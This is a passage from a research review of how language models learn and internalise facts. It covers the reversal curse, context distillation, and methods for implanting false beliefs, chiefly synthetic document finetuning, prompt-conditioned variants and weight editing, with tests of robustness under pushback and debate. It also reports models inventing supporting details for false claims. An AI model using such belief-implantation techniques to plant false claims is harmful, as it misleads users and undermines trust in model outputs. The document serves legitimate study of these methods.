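In a companion paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked models to name a person from the facts in the biography. Accuracy was close to zero regardless of the model's size or the training method, unless some training texts had put the facts before the name. Berglund and colleagues reported this failure, known as the reversal curse, at about the same time. Models also had difficulty with simple operations on facts they knew. For example, one that could give everybody's birth month did not learn to say whether the month was even-numbered unless it wrote the month down first.

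Later work has made the reversal curse look more like a problem of recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A reverse question asks for the fact's subject, defined as the entity that comes first in the article. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. When GPT-5 could reason in writing before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models.

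Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club can start from "Oasis" when it is among the options and use the direction it learned. Facts from Wikipedia also tend to appear elsewhere in other orders, so GPT-5's 9-point gap is compatible with near-total failure on facts that a model has seen in only one order.

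### How varied restatement helps

Chang and colleagues (2024) found evidence against the advice to paraphrase training texts. They inserted fictional facts into a model's pretraining at intervals. The model gained a little knowledge at each exposure and then lost some of it, and paraphrases made it learn the facts less well. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text used in each weight update. Allen-Zhu and Li used small batches, while Chang and colleagues used very large ones. When Lee, Huang and colleagues trained with small batches, a model that saw only the original document began to overfit after about 20 exposures, and paraphrases delayed this. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which also prevents overfitting, so the paraphrases added little benefit.

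Lee and colleagues then tested a stronger kind of variety. They collected 36 recent computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports that were missing from the pretraining data of the OLMo 2 models. They had a language model rewrite each document as textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions with answers. They call these rewritings auxiliary views because each one explains the content from another angle, whereas a paraphrase only changes the words.

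Every condition used the same number of tokens about the documents, so models that trained on auxiliary views saw less of the original text or none of it. Factual tests covered what the document states, and inference tests covered what follows from one or more of its statements. Each came as a sentence to complete and as a multiple-choice question. In the run closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model with its original data and settings, and added the documents for 100 steps.

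| Training texts | Factual completion (log probability) | Factual choice | Inference completion (log probability) | Inference choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Original and 9 paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
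| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

A log probability closer to zero means that the model gave the right completion a higher probability. The model that trained only on auxiliary views was the worst of the four trained models at completing factual sentences, but the best at choosing the right answer to both kinds of question. A model can therefore recall the wording of a claim better than another model does and still be worse at using its content.

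Some obvious alternative explanations do not account for the result. The exact phrase that a factual test asked for appeared in the auxiliary views for 33% of the tests, compared with 70% for the originals, so the views did not help simply by containing more of the answers. The question-and-answer format was not responsible either, since textbooks or blogs alone worked about as well. Extra knowledge in the generator does not explain the gains, because the views that worked best came from the generator with the least knowledge of the documents. But the 1-billion-weight model gained little, and even the best model in the table got more than half of the factual questions wrong.

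Lee and colleagues suspect that a broader conceptual understanding helps a model memorise particular facts. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that a fact explained in several settings becomes linked to more of the cues a question might contain.

With far more text, the gains can be much larger. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Wikipedia articles and asked it obscure questions about them. The model answered 16% correctly after training on repeated copies of the articles, 26% after training on paraphrases, and 48% after training on questions and answers made from them. In the best method, a model invented ways to study each article, such as making a timeline or a rhyme, and then wrote out the results as training text. This raised the score to 66%, as high as the original model scored with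 the right article in its prompt. On financial questions, many of which required reasoning, the trained model scored 27%, while the original model scored 44% with the documents in its prompt.

Variety also helps models learn rules for acting. In *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on records of actions in simple invented worlds, then had to choose valid actions in new situations. With the number of training steps fixed, drawing the records from 1,600 different starting examples instead of 50 raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8%. However, the same rules became harder to learn when the model was trained on more kinds of action at once. A model trained on five kinds of action predicted their outcomes correctly 98.7% of the time, while a model trained on twenty kinds was correct 47.7% of the time on the same questions.

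### Facts that don't combine

Two tests of knowledge editing from 2023 and 2024 drew attention to two-step inference. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues) asks multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by linking several facts, one of them edited. RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues) checks whether an edit also changes the other facts that should change with it. For example, if an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should name the Tiber as the nearest river. In both tests, models recalled the edited fact but often failed to infer what followed from it.

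Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found the same failure after ordinary finetuning and looked for its cause inside the model. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database, and first checked that the models could answer no more than about 6% of questions about those facts. A chaining question links two trained facts. For example, a model is trained to answer that IGFBP3 is the gene or protein expressed in the embryo, and that mecasermin is the drug that targets IGFBP3. It is then asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

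They call the difference between recall and use the Knowing–Using Gap and measure it in two ways:

accuracy gap = accuracy on the trained facts − accuracy on the combined questions

time lag = passes needed to use the facts − passes needed to recall them

Six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each trained on 1,000 facts at once, recalled 97% to 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions. Larger models did not do consistently better. Training on only the two facts behind a single question raised accuracy on chaining questions to between 30% and 61%. In one such set of runs, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights needed about 11 passes over the data to recall the facts and about 17 to use them, counting only the runs in which it learned to use them.

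Another kind of question asked what two things had in common, such as which protein carries two particular drugs. The models trained on 1,000 facts scored 77% to 98% on these questions. But they had already been trained to give that protein as the answer to a separate question about each drug, so a model could succeed by repeating that answer without combining the two facts.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the models had the missing information by copying a model's internal activity from one layer to another while it processed a chaining question. They copied only the model's own activity at the first entity's name, which added no outside information. This raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy from 11% to 54%. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The researchers infer that finetuning stores facts where the model can use them for direct recall,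 but where the middle layers, which combine facts, often can't use them. Once the model recalls a fact, the training loss on that fact almost disappears, so further training does little to move it elsewhere.

The 54% figure is an upper limit because it counts a question as solved if any pair of layers works. A model with 36 layers has about 1,300 pairs. As a control, the researchers inserted activity from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy only to 18%. But they inserted it only into the layer it came from, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed by luck.

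A second experiment avoids this problem. During finetuning, the researchers added a loss that pulled the middle layer's activity at the entity's name towards that of a later layer. They then tested the finetuned models without copying. Accuracy on chaining questions improved in all four models, and almost doubled in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 9.6% to 18.7%. This supports their explanation, but no model got above 19%, so most of the gap remains.

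### A missing claim or a missing route?

Calderon and colleagues define two terms to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't retrieve. Both use the same test. A model passes on a question if more than half of its answers over eight attempts are correct, leaving out answers too vague to grade. The model encodes a fact if it passes on at least one prompt that reproduces the fact's original context, usually about a hundred words of the article. It knows the fact if it passes on each of four questions, two direct and two reversed.

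By this standard, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and could directly recall 63.3% of those it encoded. For the most-read articles, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not directly recall. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode, so the models were probably retrieving most of the answers rather than guessing them.

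Encoding a claim is much less than internalising it. The models that read one biography per person would pass the encoding test, since they could complete the biographies, yet they answered almost no questions about the people. A model that can use a claim only to recite its source has not internalised it, even if the failure is accurately described as one of retrieval. The models in the chaining experiment had internalised the trained facts to some extent, since they answered direct questions about them, but they could rarely use those facts as a step towards something else.

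A model that first misses an answer but finds it by thinking, or when the question is reworded, can already use the claim. Finetuning the model or copying activations between its layers changes how it works, so success afterwards shows that the information was present, but not that the unchanged model would ever act on it.

Researchers can add a control to the two-step test. If the model can't name the currency in Odalys Venn's native country, they can ask the same question about a real person whose birthplace it does know. If it fails there too, it is probably bad at chaining facts in general, and its first failure is weak evidence about whether it has internalised the claim. Requiring a model to answer every related question correctly would be too strict, because it would mean that GPT-5, answering without thinking, has not internalised at least a quarter of these facts from Wikipedia.

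## How does internalising a claim differ from following it in the prompt?

A model with a claim in its prompt often answers related questions as if the claim were true. Under the most natural formal definition, a model has internalised a claim if it answers the same way without the claim in its prompt as the original model does with it. This definition is precise, and researchers can train a model to meet it. But the prompted model may only be going along with the claim, and a model that copies its answers would then be doing the same.

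### The definition as a formula

Let c be the claim, x a question and y an answer. The original model has weights θ, and training changes them to θ′. Then p_θ(y | x, c) is the probability that the original model gives the answer y with the claim in its prompt, and p_θ′(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives the same answer without it. The definition requires the two to be close on average over many questions:

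E_x [ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ) ] ≈ 0

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂( p(y) / q(y) )

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the prompted model gives often.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) come close to stating this as a definition. They define internalisation as minimising this average, and call it successful if the model behaves "as if c were provided in context". Their c is a whole document or prompt, but it could equally be a single claim.

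Suppose the claim is that cakes are baked at 450°F, and three models answer two questions with these made-up probabilities:

| Question | Answer | Original model, claim in prompt | Original model, no claim | Finetuned model, no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What temperature should I bake a cake at? | 450°F | 90% | 1% | 80% |
| | 350°F | 8% | 95% | 17% |
| | Another temperature | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| | KL divergence | | 5.54 bits | 0.05 bits |
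| My oven only reaches 400°F. Can I bake a cake in it? | No | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| | Yes | 15% | 95% | 90% |
| | KL divergence | | 3.07 bits | 2.24 bits |

Without the claim, the original model almost never answers 450°F. That answer contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.01), or 5.84 bits, to the divergence, and the other two answers bring the total down slightly to 5.54. Finetuning nearly removes the divergence on this question but barely reduces it on the question about the weak oven, where the model has to use the claim without being asked about it. After finetuning, the average over both questions is about 1.1 bits, but it would be 0.05 if the researchers had asked only about the temperature. The result therefore depends on which questions the researchers choose, a weakness the formula shares with the informal definition.

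The formula also penalises a model for being more confident in the claim than the prompted model is. A model that answered 450°F 99.8% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers would have a divergence of 0.46 bits, much worse than the finetuned model's 0.05. Yet most people would say the first model had internalised the claim more thoroughly.

Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the result. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the reverse divergence, which mainly penalises answers that the prompted model would rarely give. By that measure, the very sure model is only 0.14 bits away from the prompted model. Both versions define perfect internalisation the same way, but they measure a model's distance from it differently.

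### Context distillation

Researchers at Anthropic introduced this kind of training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), under the name context distillation. They had a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, and wanted a model to behave as if it had read them without the prompt taking up space in every conversation.

Finetuning the model on the prompt would have had a different effect from prompting it, which the researchers illustrate with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt expects 64 next. A model finetuned on the list doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64, although it recognises the sequence if somebody continues it. Finetuning on a text makes a model expect more text of that kind, while a prompt makes it respond to what the text contains. Context distillation aims for the same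 effect as a prompt. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the researchers' tests, but not all.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, described the aim of distillation as internalising the gains from a prompt, and measured how much of the gain remained without it. On ten language tasks, a model scored 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, so it kept about three quarters of the gain.

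Another of their experiments shows that a model can learn a shortcut instead. They trained a model to perform the task indicated by a number in its prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with inputs typical of its task, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because it had mostly learned to recognise the inputs. When they mixed the inputs, the scores were 70% and 16%. A model can therefore match the prompted model on a narrow set of questions without having learned what the prompt said.

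Early work distilled fixed prompts, such as a persona. Later methods, such as the one in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), distil new knowledge from documents. Each new text normally needs its own training run. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) avoids this by training a model to compress any prompt into a few special tokens. Charakorn and colleagues instead train a separate network that reads a document and, in less than a second, produces a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the language model's weights. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as the original model did with the passage in its prompt.

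Charakorn and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on the questions used in training. On 100 SQuAD examples, ordinary context distillation reached 50.6% of the prompted score after training on 20 machine-written questions about each passage, 65.0% after training on 100, and 98.8% after training on the test question itself. They suggest that their own method may have learned to rely on every later question being about the document. A good definition of internalisation should count that as a fault.

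Context distillation can teach a model to use claims that it fails to use after ordinary finetuning. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The larger models answered the questions well with the item in the prompt but poorly after finetuning on it. Park and colleagues then had each model write questions about an item and answer them with the item in its prompt. They trained the model on those questions and answers without the item, and the larger models came close to their prompted scores in mathematics and coding.

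When the item stayed in the training text, before the questions and answers, the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. They argue that a model with the item in its context already predicts the answers well, so training changes its weights very little.

### When the prompted model is only going along

The prompted model acts as the teacher in this definition. If it treats the claim as an instruction, so will a perfect copy.

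An experiment in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* suggests that a model can easily come to treat a claim in its prompt as an instruction. With only the false claim about honey in its system prompt, Llama 3.3 did poorly on three of the four measures of belief. Adding ten examples of a model going along with absurd statements, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, made the prompted model beat the finetuned one on all four measures. The examples only showed the model that it should agree with its prompt, and gave it no reason to think that honey spoils.

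Suppose c is "Pretend that cakes are baked at 450°F". Context distillation could bring the divergence close to zero and produce a model that pretends without being told to. Adding harder questions to the average would not solve this, because if the prompted model admits under questioning that it is pretending, a good copy will too. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs collapse when challenged, so a copy of one of their prompted models would count as having internalised the claim only if it gave it up just as readily.

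The objection is weaker for claims that the model has no reason to doubt. If a prompt gives a company's new address, for example, the prompted model's answers are a sensible standard. The same is true of the items in *New News*, which were deliberately plausible. The objection is strongest for claims that contradict the model's earlier training, which a prompted model is most likely to treat as part of a role. Researchers often implant claims of this kind.

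### One model for any tagged claim

Sutradhar and Roger put the claim in the prompt, inside a special tag, but wanted the model to treat it as it treats knowledge from pretraining. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, uses a single SDF run on many claims instead of a separate run for each.

Researchers used language models to write 10,280 false claims in 31 subject areas, along with documents written as if the claims were true. The claims are split equally among four kinds. Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, for example by saying that light travels more slowly than sound. Subtle claims contradict only expert knowledge. The third kind concerns events before the model's training data ends, and the fourth concerns events after that.

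Each training example starts with a claim in the tag, followed by one document about it. The training loss is computed only on the document, so the model learns to write as if the claim in the tag were established fact. The main version of Qwen3-8B was trained on 1,025 claims, with about 500 documents each. Some of the claims were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

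About 6% of the examples were conversations, including ordinary ones that the original model had answered. In those, the tag was missing, empty or unrelated to the question. Training on documents alone made the model act on false claims at a rate of 0.56 even when no tag was present.

Park and colleagues saw almost no learning when a claim came before the text that uses it. That may be an advantage here, because the model should learn how to use the tag rather than learn each claim. The researchers chose a learning rate at which the model, without the tag, believed the false claims only as much as the untrained model did. At higher rates, the model began to believe them without the tag.

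Researchers tested the model by taking a claim it had never trained on, putting it in the prompt's tag, and asking related questions. An answer failed if it cited the prompt, even if only in the model's written reasoning, because a model doesn't usually explain where it learned a fact it has internalised, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the increase came from the first 100 claims, and each further tenfold increase in the number of claims added roughly 0.1. In an appendix comparison, the rate for answers that never cite the prompt was about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000, so the higher figures may include some answers that do cite it.

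Adding documents about each claim helped less. With 40 training claims, the rate of answers that followed the claim without citing it rose from 0.21 with one document per claim to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which makes these results easier to achieve. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citing was only about 0.16 after 100 training claims but reached about 0.6 after 4,000, so the trend doesn't depend entirely on one generator's style.

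### Comparison with per-claim SDF

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 ordinary SDF models, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. For most kinds of claim, the prompt-conditioned model came close to these models on indirect questions that asked what would follow from the claim or asked for a rough estimate that depended on it. On practical tasks such as debugging code, the prompt-conditioned model cited its prompt much more often.

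Results were weak in every test for claims about events after the end of the training data. The model has no earlier knowledge of these events, and the researchers think it therefore attributes the claims to the prompt instead of treating them as something it already knew, even though they contradict nothing it learned in training.

Some answers defend the claim in detail. In one case, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a question cited Apple's own history page, which gives Cupertino in 1976. A version of the model OLMo 2 replied with an invented street address for the first office in Seattle and an invented rebranding in 2006 that had supposedly caused the confusion. SDF models invent supporting details in a similar way.

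The per-claim SDF models kept asserting the tagged claim under push-back more often than the prompt-conditioned model did. In the push-back test, the user asks whether the claim is accurate, objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite. On a set of 80 claims, the original model still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. The SDF models also did better in every category of questions that presupposed the real fact, such as a question about ferry routes when the tagged claim placed New York in the Himalayas.

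Both methods had the side effect of making models more likely to call invented things real, and the effect was larger for per-claim SDF. Asked whether things such as a made-up mineral called orrenite were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.01, the prompt-conditioned model 0.12 and the SDF models 0.34. Documents about things that don't exist seem to have less of this effect when a tag marks the claim they depend on.

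### Citing the source

Counting a citation as a failure holds the prompt-conditioned model to a stricter standard than the SDF model, which has no tag in its prompt to cite. The gap on practical tasks partly reflects this difference. Citing a source also doesn't always mean doubting it, since a person may believe a date and still mention the encyclopedia it came from.

Judging what counts as a citation can also be difficult. In one published transcript, the tag contains the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model is asked for an estimate "based on this account". The model's reasoning includes the phrase "as per the given account", yet the judge classified the answer as belief without citation. The model may have been echoing the question or referring to the tag.

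Even so, citations can reveal compliance that can't be seen from the answers alone. Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model in the study, acted on about 90% of the claims after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. Without the citation rule, this would have looked like one of the study's best results, but the rate without citing stayed at or below 0.2. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of the model's apparent belief was tag-following.

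### What reinforcement learning adds

To make the model cite the prompt less, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. The model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, and a second language model graded them. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the tagged claim without citing the prompt, and 0 otherwise. When the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant, an answer earned a reward for matching the original model's answer.

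After reinforcement learning, the model cited its prompt less often on new kinds of question and matched per-claim SDF on some tests. The training also helped with claims in unfamiliar formats. Before it, Qwen3-8B's rate without citing the prompt fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 when a news article or policy document replaced the single sentence in the tag. Afterwards, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format.

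Gains under pressure were smaller. The model held out against push-back in 55% of conversations, up from 47%, but did slightly worse on questions that took the truth for granted. If the stage had made belief much deeper, both should have improved. The reward favoured less citing, so the drop in citing is weak evidence of belief on its own. The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, showed little sign that the model treated the tagged claims as false, either before or after this stage.

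Unsuccessful attempts show how hard it is to train a model to treat a claim in its prompt as its own knowledge. An early reward gave credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then acted on 95% of the claims, but when it did so in answering direct questions, it cited the prompt 78% to 93% of the time. Another run added a KL divergence penalty for moving too far from the original model's answers, which kept the model from believing the claims at all. The penalty resembles the formula for context distillation, and its failure fits the objection to that formula. The original model almost always says where a tagged claim came from, so a model that stays close to its answers can't also treat the claim as its own knowledge.

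Context distillation works better with a different teacher. In a side experiment, Sutradhar and Roger first trained separate SDF models to believe individual claims, then trained one model with the tag to imitate their reasoning and answers. Its belief rate came close to that of the SDF models. Training the teachers took a lot of resources, and most of them could not give a consistent account of a world in which their claim was true. But the result suggests that the main problem with the formula is the target the trained model has to match.

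### Weights or prompt?

Even the mathematical difference between a prompt and a weight change is less sharp than it seems. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a model's computation with a text in its prompt gives the same output as a computation without the text but with slightly different weights. In the simplest case, let a be the output of an attention layer without the text, a′ its output with the text, and W the weight matrix that comes next. The change

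ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the rest of the network receives the same input as it would with the text in the prompt. This is a change of the same simple type, known as rank one, that Meng and colleagues used to move the Eiffel Tower.

Dherin and colleagues show that a change in the weights can't be the whole difference between internalising a claim and following it in the prompt. They don't show that the two are the same, because no model actually computes the weight change that would reproduce the prompt's effect, and that change is different for every token the model processes. Training has to put the claim in the weights with a single change that works for every question.

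Where a claim is stored does not determine how the model treats it. A model can hold a claim in its weights and only recite it, while the prompt-conditioned model, which gets the claim from a tag in its prompt, often treats it as something it remembers. Its weights contain a general habit of accepting what the tag contains, so deleting the tag removes the claim. Under this report's definition, the model has not internalised the claim, because training never taught it that claim.

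An experiment that needs a model to act on a false claim in one conversation may not need the claim to be stored in the weights. It does need the model to behave as it would if it had learned the claim in pretraining, and the push-back results show that current prompt-conditioned models often don't. For a developer who wants a model to keep a claim or a value in every conversation, storage in the weights is essential, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the claim as true.

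## Which behaviours show how deeply a model believes a claim?

If a model believes a claim deeply, the claim should affect its work even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and the model should keep the belief when challenged. On both tests, claims implanted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often behave like ordinary knowledge, provided they don't contradict basic facts about the world. But the same model can pass one test and fail another on the same claim, and the measured rate of belief depends heavily on how researchers count unclear answers.

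### Four question formats

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, introduced the four measures that the honey experiment later used. The measures differ in whether the question makes the model consider that the claim might be false, and in whether the model may reason before answering. The example questions below are made up.

| Format | Example for the cake claim | What it misses |
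|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge (four options) | "What oven temperature do bakers recommend for cakes?" 300°F, 400°F, 450°F or 500°F | The true answer may not be among the options, so the model may only be guessing what the question wants |
| MCQ Distinguish (two options) | The same question, with 350°F and 450°F | The model only has to prefer one answer, and random guessing scores 50% |
| Open-Ended Belief | "How should I heat my oven for a sponge cake?" | Nothing gives the model a reason to doubt the claim |
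| Generative Distinguish | Two long descriptions of baking, one true and one false, and the question of which is more likely to be true | It shows the model's verdict on reflection, but not what the model does when nobody asks for a verdict |

Wang and colleagues implanted 12 false claims in versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the first three formats, the finetuned models favoured the false version in every class of claim. Generative Distinguish was the hardest test, and scores on it fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

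On plausible claims, an ordinary model with the false description in its system prompt scored at least as well as the finetuned models, so the formats did not distinguish SDF from this much simpler method. The prompted model fell far behind only on the egregious claims. The questions in all four formats are also about the claim itself, so they don't test whether a model would use the claim in a task where the oven temperature is only a detail.

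### The SDF recipe

SDF begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake claim, it says that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. SDF therefore implants several related claims, and a belief rate for "the cake claim" covers all of them. The extra detail makes the description more believable and answers awkward side questions, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.

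A language model then turns this description into training documents:

1. It lists the key facts in the description.
2. For each fact, it thinks of kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. It develops each kind into several specific ideas and writes documents from them.
4. It criticises each document and writes a revised version.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision brought only a modest benefit. In later tests, Slocum and colleagues also found that documents work best when they are consistent with the universe context and state its content directly, and that realism matters much less.

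Slocum and colleagues added a short tag, which the training loss ignores, to the start of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, a finetuned model tends to mention its implanted claim where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy brought up Relyvrio, the drug in its implanted claim.

In the main experiments, the researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. The model typically came to believe a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but more documents helped with egregious claims. One egregious claim was that code reviewers habitually skip anything below an "ignore" comment. The open-ended belief rate for this claim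 was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on the same 2,000.

### Four classes of claim and three methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, in the same four classes of plausibility that Sutradhar and Roger used.

| Class | Claims | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes are baked at 450°F | Basic, widely known facts |
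| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | Reports of the real event in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed | Nothing in the training data |

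These classes are rough, but plausibility predicts how well SDF works. The best predictor was the probability the original model gave the false option in a two-way choice, which had an r² of nearly 0.6 with most of the belief measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

The researchers compared SDF with strong versions of two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one for each claim. The chosen prompts worked better than pasting in the universe context or showing the model 20 sample exchanges, eight of which supported the claim.

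For direct weight editing they used AlphaEdit, a descendant of the method that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. It looks for a change Δ to a weight matrix that links a subject to a new object, but it allows only changes that leave other facts alone. If the columns of K₀ are the model's internal activity on a large body of ordinary text, the change must satisfy

ΔK₀ ≈ 0,

so that (W + Δ)K₀ ≈ WK₀ and the layer treats that text as before.

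AlphaEdit requires each claim to be a short sentence with one subject and one object, so the researchers had to break the universe context into pieces. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment, while a fuller sentence mixes other information into the internal state that represents the subject. Editing several rewordings of each piece didn't consistently improve the results. The poor results below therefore show that this kind of editing is bad at implanting a whole story, which is a harder task than it was designed for.

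### Does the claim affect other tasks?

Slocum and colleagues test generality in three ways. They give the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe, in which it has to supply the temperature itself. They ask about the claim's causal implications, such as those for heat safety in a commercial bakery. They also ask for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

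Prompted models and SDF models used most of the implanted claims in practical tasks, although both did worse on the egregious ones. Both also applied the claims when answering causal questions and making estimates, which the edited models mostly failed to do. A false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF's success in the practical tasks is the more impressive result, because its training documents look like articles and textbooks, not like the tasks.

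The estimates are weaker evidence than they appear. One implanted claim is that in 2018 Dr Elena Marconi, who is fictional, discovered that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In one published example, the models estimated the annual tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million and the prompted model's was $23 million, and both cited the invented tendency as a reason for the demand. The edited model did not mention the claim and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model's answer therefore counts as using the claim, even though its figure is almost the same as the edited model's.

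The grading model checks for details that appear only in the false description, so the estimates partly measure how readily a model mentions the claim. SDF is known to increase that tendency, and the tag and the web pages reduce it but don't eliminate it. Code in which a model sets an oven to 450°F is better evidence of belief, because the oven would run at that temperature.

Direct questions can miss large differences in generality. In one experiment, the researchers generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. Lee and colleagues' auxiliary views had a similar advantage over paraphrases, although those experiments taught models true information.

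*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training material, but the training still affected their performance on a gender-bias test.

Slocum and colleagues also tested generality by translating their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Although all the training documents were in English, the SDF models favoured the false claims as often in these languages as in English. The prompted models did too, so the test did not distinguish between the methods.

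### Does the claim survive pressure?

A prompted model can use a claim widely without being committed to it, so Slocum and colleagues also tested robustness. They started from open-ended questions about the claim and added pressure of several kinds:

- **Self-scrutiny.** A system prompt tells the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles.
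- **Critique.** The model reads a text that recommends 450°F and has to identify what is false in it.
- **Debate.** Over four turns, a second model (Claude 4 Sonnet) points out contradictions and tries to persuade the first that the claim is false.
- **Longer reasoning.** The model has to think for longer before it answers.

The published bar charts show the following pattern for the behavioural tests.

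| Test | Prompting | Weight editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | High, except for egregious claims | Low | High, except for egregious claims |
| Causal implications and estimates | Claims generalise | Claims mostly fail to generalise | Claims generalise |
| Self-scrutiny | Large drop in belief | Low | Slight drop |
| Critique | Large drop | Low | Most claims survive, but some egregious ones don't |
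| Debate | Models often abandon the claim | Low | Most claims survive, but some egregious ones don't |

These differences show in the models' answers about the Kansas amendment, which voters rejected. When the system prompt told the models to answer according to what they really believed, the prompted model answered that the amendment had been defeated, while the SDF model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the critique test, where both models had to find a falsehood, the prompted model immediately identified the false result and gave the correct one. The SDF model produced a muddled objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

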